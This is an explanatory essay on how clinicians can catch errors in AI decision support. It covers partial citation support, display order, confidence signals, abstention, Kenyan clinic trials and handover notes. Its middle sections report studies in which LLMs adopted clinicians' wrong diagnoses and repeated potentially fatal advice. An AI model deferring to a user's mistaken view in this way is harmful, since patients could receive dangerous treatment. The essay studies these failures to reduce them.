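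Many citations support only part of a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 LLMs to answer 222 invented clinical questions from four heart and diabetes guidelines and to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Most of the models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims, but far fewer of the quotations supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5, a recent model from Anthropic, supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. An LLM made these judgements, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70.

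One claim was that a woman should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A reader who saw that most of the claim matched the quotation could easily assume that the rest did too. Other claims changed "should" to "must", or applied advice for people with diabetes to everyone.

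The models had usually read the missing evidence but failed to quote it. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM search the same guideline sections for that evidence, the supported share of Claude Opus 5's claims rose to 85.1%. Instructions to quote support for every point also improved most models, so makers can fix part of the problem. However, even a fully supported claim can be wrong, since the guideline itself may be out of date. A working link shows only that a source exists, and *When fluency outpaces provenance* says a reader also needs to know whether the source supports the claim and whether it suits the case at hand.

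Citations also don't help clinicians find omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is the main problem with AI summaries of notes and is harder to detect than invented information. If a summary leaves out Mrs Adler's allergy, there is no citation for the doctor to check.

People often don't open the sources they have. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite a study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people without expert training decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the evidence one click away in the same display. Participants named the evidence as their most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used the evidence less often when they also had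 a written explanation. A fluent paragraph above the citations may therefore discourage people from checking them.

Citations can influence people who never open them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which answers with more citations seemed more credible, regardless of how well the citations supported them. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they judged answers by gut feeling as well as by their sources, and references gave them a sense of security. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted advice much more when the system split it into single claims, each with a link to a guideline. Single claims are easier to check, but higher trust does not show that clinicians checked them.

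### What physicians did with CORA's citations

Chanda and colleagues tested what happens when physicians do read the passages. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own.

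Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. We can use these counts to test the earlier formula for assisted accuracy.

| First answers | Decisions | Right at the end, by the formula | Right at the end, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA both right | 473 | 473 | 467 |
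| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 31 |
| Physician and CORA both wrong | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 614 | 608 |

The formula predicts 473 + 110 + 31 = 614 right answers, and the physicians gave 608. The difference comes from six decisions in which a physician dropped a right answer that CORA agreed with, which the formula assumes never happens. Perhaps something in the passages raised a doubt, or the physician clicked on the wrong option. The formula also assumes that no physician finds the right answer when their first answer and CORA's are both wrong, and none did.

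RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171) and RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48). These are averages, and the rates differed greatly depending on whether an answer's citations looked supportive.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

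When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they followed it almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. They gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases (65%) and switched to a right answer in 77% of cases.

Following apparent support was still a reasonable strategy on average. When a citation looked supportive and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions. Physicians who saw no support kept nearly all of their own right answers, but they also rejected 33 of CORA's 50 right ones. CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the physicians achieved with its help.

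The study did not randomise perceived support, which limits what readers can conclude from the second table. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and someone already inclined to accept the answer may have read the passages more generously. In that case, doubt about their own answer would have caused both the rating and the switch. Questions with convincing passages may also have been harder in other ways. The right-hand column covers only 23 and 25 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much the citations helped or harmed overall, or how many answers the physicians would have corrected just by thinking again.

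The conditions also differed from those on a ward. Physicians had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, before they could continue. They did not see which guideline or book a passage came from, and a well-known source might have made a weak passage more persuasive. If physicians who had to assess the evidence were still misled by it, clinicians who only notice a citation are unlikely to do better.

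An outdated guideline, or one for a different group of patients, can support a wrong answer, so Chanda and colleagues go slightly too far when they maintain that no source could truly have done so. Their proposed remedies would still help in many cases. They suggest that systems should warn when the search found little, and distinguish a passage that proves the answer from one that only concerns the same disease or drug. They also call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

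### Information about the tool as a whole

Knowing where a tool tends to fail can help a clinician who can't verify an individual answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but fails in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. If Mrs Adler's doctor knew that the image reader often mistakes fluid for pneumonia, Mrs Adler's swollen ankles would be a similar cue to question a pneumonia reading. An overall accuracy figure would not give the doctor such a cue, because it is the same for every patient.

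To check a tool's limits, staff need at least four kinds of information. The first is its intended use, meaning which patients and decisions it is for. The second is a description of the patients whose data it was trained on, so that staff can see whether their own patients are similar. The third is which groups it is known to make more errors for, such as people with dark skin for some skin-cancer software. The fourth is its accuracy in the hospital that uses it.

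Local accuracy matters because the same alert can be right more often on one ward than on another. Suppose a sepsis alert detects 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. On a ward where 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 16 of them and 98 others, so only 14% of its alerts are right. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so 67% are right. A nurse who knows only the maker's figures of 80% and 10% can't tell how likely an alert is to be right.

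In 2020, Sendak, Gao and colleagues at Duke proposed a one-page format for such information, the "Model Facts" label, based on medicine labels. Their example, for a sepsis model, lists the target population, the source and dates of the training data, and the model's accuracy in each setting where it was tested. It warns that the model was not trained or evaluated on intensive-care patients, and that patients wrongly treated for sepsis face the risks of unnecessary antibiotics and fluids. It adds that a high score comes without an explanation, so clinicians have to weigh it against everything else they know. For Mrs Adler's nurse, the warning about fluids would have been more useful than a list of the factors behind the score.

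There is little evidence that staff read such labels. The 2020 paper proposed a design but did not test whether clinicians consulted the label or made better decisions with it. People rarely click on sources, which suggests that few staff would open a separate page during a shift. Duke now requires clinicians to complete a course of about 11 minutes before they can use Scout. Every user therefore sees the information once, but may not remember it when an unusual patient arrives.

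For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with clinicians, other staff, patients, caregivers and students. Each session had 20 to 29 participants. They wanted more information about tools that propose treatments than about tools that only inform. Human review of automated decisions was the item most often considered critical, by 84% of participants, which makes it especially important that reviewers have what they need to check those decisions. A technical briefing of up to 20 minutes on how explanations work did not substantially change participants' requirements. The panel was small and self-selected, and the workshops recorded what people wanted rather than what they used. Bjelogrlic and colleagues present the method, not the percentages, as their result.

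### What regulators require staff to see

Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software that gives clinicians recommendations can still stay outside US device regulation only if it is intended to let them independently review the basis for those recommendations. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the method used to produce the recommendations, the data behind that method, and the validation results. This condition does not create a general duty to inform staff.

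Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of certified electronic record systems to provide 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, training data, known risks, fairness and external validation. The rule requires access only for a limited set of identified users, so a hospital's informatics team may see the information while the nurse who receives the alert does not. A score the hospital bought from another company may come without it. In December 2025, ASTP, the office responsible for the rule, proposed removing these requirements as part of wider deregulation. Hospitals that rely on the information would be wise to require it in their contracts.

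The text of the EU's AI Act goes further. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. The instructions go to the "deployer", which in health care is usually the hospital, so the hospital still has to pass them on to ward staff. Patients have separate rights to information.

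These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The December 2027 date applies to software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the August 2028 date to an image reader that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification, like Mrs Adler's. Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their makers later change the design significantly, so some hospitals may still be using older tools without Article 13 instructions well after 2028.

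## The order of advice, prompts and confidence signals at the bedside

The EU's AI Act requires a design that helps people stay aware of automation bias, but it does not specify what that design should be. Makers and hospitals can choose when the AI's output appears, what is shown with it, and whether it appears for every patient. Each choice can help with a particular step in catching an error, and most take some of the clinician's time.

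### Human-first order

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's keep their view independent and are unlikely to overlook a disagreement. A doctor who has just typed "heart failure" will notice if the software then displays "pneumonia". If the doctor had seen "pneumonia" first, they might never have learned that they would have disagreed.

So far the order has made little difference to final accuracy, both in Xu and colleagues' experiments and in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Committing to an answer first doesn't make people keep it. The physicians who tested CORA all answered first, yet Chanda and colleagues found that when CORA was wrong, they gave up about a third of their right answers. Answering first does leave a record of what the doctor thought unaided, which a colleague can later compare with the AI's output.

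The assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient. An early suggestion could prompt a doctor to ask about a symptom such as swollen ankles, but it could also lead the doctor to stop asking questions too soon. Because the doctor sees the suggestion before reaching a judgement, there is no unaided judgement to compare it with.

If recording a judgement takes 15 seconds, a doctor who sees 25 patients spends about six minutes of the shift on it. The delay matters more than the effort when a patient may need treatment within minutes, so software that detects a collapsed lung should show the finding immediately.

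### When the AI repeats the clinician's guess

Asking for the clinician's view before showing the AI's advice has a weakness if the software passes that view to the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight LLMs. Each version first analysed a case without clinician input, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to make its own analysis.

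The models' answers moved towards the clinician's anyway. The share of runs in which a model's list shared at least three diagnoses with an expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Expert lists, which contained the correct diagnosis, made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to include it, though some of that gain came from the models repeating the list. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, as an inexperienced doctor's might, the models became 5.4 points less likely to include it.

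Models varied widely around that average. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning switched off and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, so a hospital that chooses a faster, cheaper setting may get a more suggestible assistant. The models also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

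A doctor who types "pneumonia" and gets "pneumonia" back may mistake one opinion for two. The simplest remedy is to run the AI first and show its answer only after the doctor has committed to a judgement. The doctor can then share their reasoning and ask for a second answer. But this remedy fails if the AI can read the doctor's guess in the notes, such as "treat as pneumonia" in Mrs Adler's record.

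Lopez and colleagues also tried telling the model that the clinician was uncertain, which recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input in three recent models and preserved the benefit of expert input. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut repetition of potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3%, but took 20 times the computing. Prompt changes may not be dependable, however. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, which simulated patients with biased views of their own illness, found that they gave six LLMs only limited protection.

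### Prompts that make the user think

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

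Clinical work since then suggests that requiring clinicians to take an action does not guarantee that they think it through. CORA's physicians, for example, had to judge every cited passage, but wrong answers still often misled them.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried to encourage doctors to check the AI's diagnosis without forcing them to. Their display puts the diagnosis next to four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. These images remind the doctor what the disease looks like, so that the doctor can compare it with the patient's X-ray. They do not explain how the model reached its diagnosis.

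Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, using each of four displays for three X-rays. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. The table shows the physicians' average accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| With heat map | 65% | 25% |
| With four reference images | 69% | 27% |

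The reference images gave the best results when the AI was right, but their five-point lead over the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, the images made no difference. Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI fails. But without help, physicians were right on only 24% of the films the AI got wrong, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The same was true of the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

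Solomon and colleagues also give 70% as the overall accuracy with reference images, but that figure is for the films the AI got right. Accuracy across all the films would be about 55%, compared with 52% for the diagnosis alone.

The most encouraging result is that when physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis, they were right about 30% of the time with reference images and 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone, although these subgroups are small. An obvious weakness of the design is that all four images show the disease the AI named. Mrs Adler's doctor would compare her film with four cases of pneumonia and none of heart failure, and would probably think it resembled pneumonia.

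### Confidence signals from other models

A confidence figure such as "pneumonia, 87%" could help a doctor decide when to look more closely, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 films with that figure show pneumonia. Even then, the figure comes from the same model as the label, whereas a second source might reveal something the model missed.

After their earlier trial with planted errors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They recruited 72 physicians, again trained in using LLMs. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors that mattered clinically.

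Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different companies produced the rating. According to the plan registered before the trial, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, each model would output its confidence in the recommendation as a percentage, and the average would set the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green meant 100%, and orange covered everything in between. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light.

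Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Few other randomised results show a change to the display making physicians better at working with partly wrong advice. Physicians can read a colour in almost no time, but producing it requires running three extra models for each question.

The true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. The score also averages all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting more of the correct advice. If all of it came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain in those was about 15 points. Because the same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, the trial can't show which helped.

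Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. Errors are rarer in a hospital, so a red light there would more often be a false alarm, just as a sepsis alert is on a ward with little sepsis. Suppose the light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. At the trial's error rate, 89% of red lights would mark a wrong recommendation, but only 30% would if one recommendation in 20 were wrong. Doctors may stop looking at the light if seven in ten warnings are false.

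### When the checking models share the error

The traffic light works only if the checking models make different mistakes from the model they are checking. Suppose each of three checkers is fully confident in 20 out of 100 wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be fully confident in about one of the 100 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), which will get a green light. Now suppose 15 of the 100 contain an error that every model misses. Each checker may still be fully confident in only 20, so it would do just as well when tested alone, but 15 wrong recommendations will get a green light.

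The registered plan gives some reason to worry about this, because one of the three checkers was GPT-5.1, from the same model family as the adviser. Planted errors also make a checker's work easier. When a researcher inserts a flaw into a sound recommendation, other models are not especially likely to make the same mistake. They are more likely to share the mistakes that LLMs make by themselves, since they learn from much of the same text and read the same notes. Lopez and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen, as the same kind of misleading clinician input significantly reduced the accuracy of 14 of the 21 versions they tested.

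Because Mrs Adler's penicillin allergy is not in her note, three other models reading the same note as the assistant could rate its penicillin recommendation at 100%. The green light would then make the doctor less likely to question a dangerous drug. Asking Mrs Adler about allergies would help catch the error, but adding a fourth model to read the same note would not. Hospitals could reduce the risk by labelling the light "other models agree, based on the note" instead of using green, which suggests a safety check.

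### Abstention

An AI can abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low, information is missing, or the patient is unlike those in its training data. If it abstains in a case it would have got wrong, staff have no wrong advice to resist. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right when it answers them all. If it instead abstains in the 20 where it is least confident, and those include six of its ten errors, it makes only four errors in the other 80. Its accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 90% to 95%.

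The drawback is that clinicians handle 20 cases without help, including 14 that the AI would have answered correctly. The AI is also confident in its four remaining errors, and these reach doctors who have learned that it is nearly always right when it answers. Some tools would abstain too often to be practical. CORA's search, for example, rated its material insufficient for more than half of the test questions.

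Evidence from clinicians is much thinner here than for the other designs. In both Qazi and colleagues' trial and the reference-image experiment, the AI gave a diagnosis for every case where the researchers made it available, however doubtful the diagnosis. Whatever the right threshold, an abstention has to be visible. If the image reader leaves Mrs Adler's film unmarked, the doctor may think it found nothing wrong. A message such as "No reading: image quality too low" gives the doctor a reason to examine the film.

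### AI as a second reader in Kenyan clinics

An AI used as a second reader comments only after the clinician has taken the history, examined the patient and chosen a treatment. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built such a tool, called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship.

In the first version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that they used it in only 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. The clinicians who most need a second opinion may not know they need it, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background.

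Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far. Within about three seconds, it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

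Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Even the final version could not help clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

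Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared almost 40,000 patient visits to the two groups in early 2025. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 records. In the main study period, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

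OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, employed seven of its authors, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The physicians rated what clinicians wrote, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

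Clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one part still red, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts, so having to acknowledge a pop-up had evidently changed little. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues at each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The figure fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

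This measure counts how often clinicians follow alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. A clinician who correctly rejects a wrong alert scores the same as one who ignores a right one, and ranking people by this measure puts pressure on both to follow alerts. The table shows how well the final colour matched the physicians' ratings, and includes visits in which the tool ran without showing the clinician anything.

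| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

Red identified riskier visits, but the raters found no error in more than half of the diagnoses that ended in red, and they found one in a third of the treatments that ended in green. These figures are rough because the raters agreed with one another only moderately, though they do show that green did not rule out an error. GPT-4o may have approved some wrong diagnoses because the notes it read already contained the clinician's diagnosis, and it was the most suggestible model in Lopez and colleagues' study.

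*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was too small to reliably detect reductions much smaller than a half, so a modest benefit remains possible.

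An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It considered 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of these decisions were not clinically justified. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians were presumably rejecting too much of it. No serious harm was linked to the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the checking took little time.

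### Alert fatigue and alerts only on disagreement

Alert fatigue means people stop paying attention to alerts because they see too many. Korom and colleagues noticed it in testing as soon as they set the threshold for flagging a problem too low. At one stage, red alerts appeared for missing history details that Penda's clinicians did not routinely record, so Penda relaxed the rule. Even so, when the study began, 45% of visits with the tool triggered a red alert at the first check of at least one part of the record. By the end, 35% did. Korom and colleagues attribute the fall to clinicians learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts.

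Showing the AI's answer only when it differs from the clinician's also reduces the number of answers the clinician has to review. In the earlier example, the clinician is right in 80 of 100 cases, the AI is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question they disagree in 26 cases, so the clinician sees 26 alerts instead of 100 answers and can spend more time on each. This works only if the clinician answers first, since the software needs that answer to detect a disagreement.

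The AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. A clinician will soon learn that deferring to it is usually correct, which makes it harder to stick with their own judgment in the other eight. In two further cases, both the clinician and the AI are wrong and the software shows nothing, which the clinician can easily mistake for confirmation.

Staff may also pay less attention to the explanations attached to alerts over time. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses, who said that explanations mattered most for establishing trust in a new tool and less once they knew it. Conflicting explanations did not trouble them much if the alert was accurate. Every alert they saw was accurate, so the interviews cannot show how they would respond to a wrong one. But a design that depends on staff reading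 the explanation every time will probably become less effective as they get used to the tool.

### One screen for Mrs Adler

The following screen for Mrs Adler's emergency doctor combines several of these designs. The image reader analyses her X-ray as soon as it arrives, but the software withholds the label and does not give the doctor's answer to any model.

| Step | What appears | Why |
|---|---|---|
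| 1 | The X-ray without a label, and a box for the two most likely causes | The doctor forms a view first, and has to consider an alternative |
| 2 | The software's label beside the doctor's answer, with two confirmed X-rays of pneumonia and two of heart failure | Any disagreement is visible, and the comparison does not favour the AI's diagnosis |
| 3 | When someone orders fluids: "These can harm a patient with heart failure. Are her ankles swollen?" | The question appears even if the doctor and the software agree |
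| 4 | "Allergy status not recorded. Ask the patient." The assistant names no antibiotic until the doctor answers | No model can find an allergy that the note omits |
| 5 | A red pop-up, only if the doctor orders a drug that conflicts with the recorded allergy | Interruptions stay rare and are nearly always justified |

Suppose the doctor enters "pneumonia" first and "heart failure" second. At step 2 the software agrees with the first choice, so a system that showed alerts only on disagreement would show nothing, and Mrs Adler would get the fluids. Step 3 still applies because it depends on the harm the treatment could do. The doctor looks at Mrs Adler's ankles, stops the fluids and orders a heart scan. At step 4 Mrs Adler describes what penicillin did to her throat, which the assistant can then take into account.

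The screen leaves out the "87%" confidence figure because the doctor cannot check it and it might make the label more persuasive. If the hospital has the data, the screen could show how many of the software's last 100 pneumonia labels a radiologist confirmed. A doctor who wants to know whether the software responded to something outside the lungs can open the heat map with one click.

The sequence might take 45 seconds, most of it at steps 1 and 4. That seems reasonable for a breathless 74-year-old who is about to receive two treatments that could harm her, but not for every patient with a cough. If the question about fluids appeared for every patient, doctors would learn to click past it. The hospital should limit it to patients who could realistically have heart failure, and count how often it changes an order. No trial has tested this combination, and the steps may work less well together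 than the evidence for each one suggests.

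## Explaining the decision to colleagues

A screen like the one designed for Mrs Adler's emergency doctor helps only the person looking at it. Once Mrs Adler moves to the ward, the staff there depend on what colleagues have written down or told them.

A team can catch what one clinician misses because its members notice and know different things. The nurse who helped Mrs Adler onto the trolley noticed that her ankles were swollen. The pharmacist knows which brand-name drugs contain a penicillin. The night nurse will hear Mrs Adler's breathing get worse after the fluids start.

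AI weakens this protection when staff pass on its output as fact without saying that it came from AI. Once "right-sided pneumonia" is in the emergency doctor's note, the ward doctor may copy it into the admission plan and give it as the reason for the antibiotic. The pharmacist then sees three matching entries by two doctors, all based on the same AI output.

Suppose pneumonia and heart failure are equally likely at first, and each independent opinion of "pneumonia" is four times as likely if Mrs Adler has pneumonia as if she has heart failure. Three independent opinions would make the odds of pneumonia 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. One opinion copied twice leaves the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. The record looks the same either way, so the pharmacist can't tell whether the chance of error is one in 65 or one in five.

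### What the next person needs to know

A useful explanation from a clinician includes what the AI's output was, what the clinician thought before seeing it, what they decided and why, and what finding would change the decision. Colleagues who know the clinician's earlier view can tell whether the clinician and the AI reached their opinions separately. If the clinician saw the AI's output first, they should say that they had no earlier view. Colleagues on the next shift can then look for the finding that would change the decision.

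Research on what staff want covers only part of explaining a decision to colleagues. In the Geneva workshops, Bjelogrlic and colleagues found that 68% of participants considered it essential to explain the factors behind an AI output, and the same share wanted to know the model's confidence. Sixty percent considered it essential to be told when AI was in use. None of the 20 items in the final list covers what the clinician thought before seeing the output.

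Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, surveyed 23 health professionals who treated patients with both cancer and COVID-19. Almost all (96%) wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 87% wanted to know which factors contributed to it. The participants then tried a tool that advised whether to admit such patients, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding.

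In that study, the tool wrongly recommended sending home two of the ten test patients. Both needed admission because of complications of cancer or its treatment, which the tool did not consider. A list of contributing factors cannot include one the model never received, but a colleague can add it, for example by saying "the score ignores her chemotherapy".

### The note, the order, the pharmacy and the case meeting

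The note needs the most care because people read it long after its author has gone home. Strong and colleagues describe fieldwork with hospital coding specialists who treated the AI's output as a "rough draft" to check and correct. The note should likewise present a diagnosis from software as a draft until someone confirms it. Mrs Adler's could read: "Image software: pneumonia, not yet read by a radiologist. My view before the X-ray: heart failure. Treating for infection because I cannot exclude it. Review after heart scan." When the radiologist reads the X-ray, someone has to update the note.

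A nurse who receives an alert needs the measurements behind it and the doctor's current view of the patient. If the doctor only orders a litre of fluid, the nurse knows what to give but has no reason to check against the patient's condition. The doctor could add: "This is for possible sepsis, after a software alert. I first suspected heart failure. Stop and call me if her breathing gets worse." The nurse also has information to give the doctor, such as the patient's swollen ankles.

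The pharmacist usually checks an order against the record without seeing the patient. For the penicillin, the pharmacist needs to know that an AI assistant suggested it from the note, whether the doctor had another drug in mind, why the doctor accepted the suggestion, and which drug to use if Mrs Adler turns out to be allergic. "No known allergies" and "nobody has asked about allergies" must be different entries, so that the pharmacist knows to phone the ward in the second case.

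Several people at a case meeting can form independent views, but they lose that chance if the first slide shows the AI's label. The chair can instead show the film without the label, ask the most junior members to speak first, and then reveal the AI's output. The minutes should record the group's first view, the AI's output, the decision and the reasons for it, any dissent, and the result that would reopen the case.

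### Handover

The best-known evidence on handover concerns I-PASS, a structure named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after junior doctors adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

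The study had no comparison hospitals without the programme, and the programme included training and observation as well as the five-part structure. However, harm that staff could not have prevented barely changed, so a general improvement in patients' health is a less likely explanation.

This evidence predates current AI tools, so applying it to them is an inference. The contingency plan and receiver's summary in I-PASS should help a team question an AI output. But a well-structured handover can also pass on a wrong diagnosis efficiently, because I-PASS does not require the speaker to say where the diagnosis came from.

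A poor handover for Mrs Adler would be: "Seventy-four, right-sided pneumonia on X-ray, septic. Needs a penicillin and fluids. Repeat bloods in the morning." A better one adds the origin of each claim to the I-PASS structure:

| Part | What the clinicians tell each other |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Mrs Adler, 74. She could get worse tonight." |
| Patient summary | "Cough, breathlessness, swollen ankles. Before the X-ray I thought heart failure. The software labelled the film pneumonia, but no radiologist has read it. The sepsis alert came from her lactate, which heart failure can also raise." |
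| Action list | "I'm treating for infection because I can't exclude it, but I've held the fluids. She needs a heart scan tonight. Software drafted the note and it has no allergy entry, so ask her before the first antibiotic dose." |
| Contingency | "If the scan shows heart failure, treat that and review the antibiotic. If her blood pressure falls, reconsider sepsis and call the senior doctor." |
| Synthesis | The ward doctor repeats: "X-ray unconfirmed, no fluids before the scan, ask about allergies first." |

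The better version takes about a minute. The ward team learns that the diagnosis is uncertain and which two checks to make before treatment can do harm.

### How nurses relayed alerts at Duke

The use of Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, is a well-documented example of staff explaining AI outputs to one another. An earlier alert system at Duke had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), which draws on the project team's own experience, reports that Duke therefore sent the new system's alerts to a small group of rapid response nurses.

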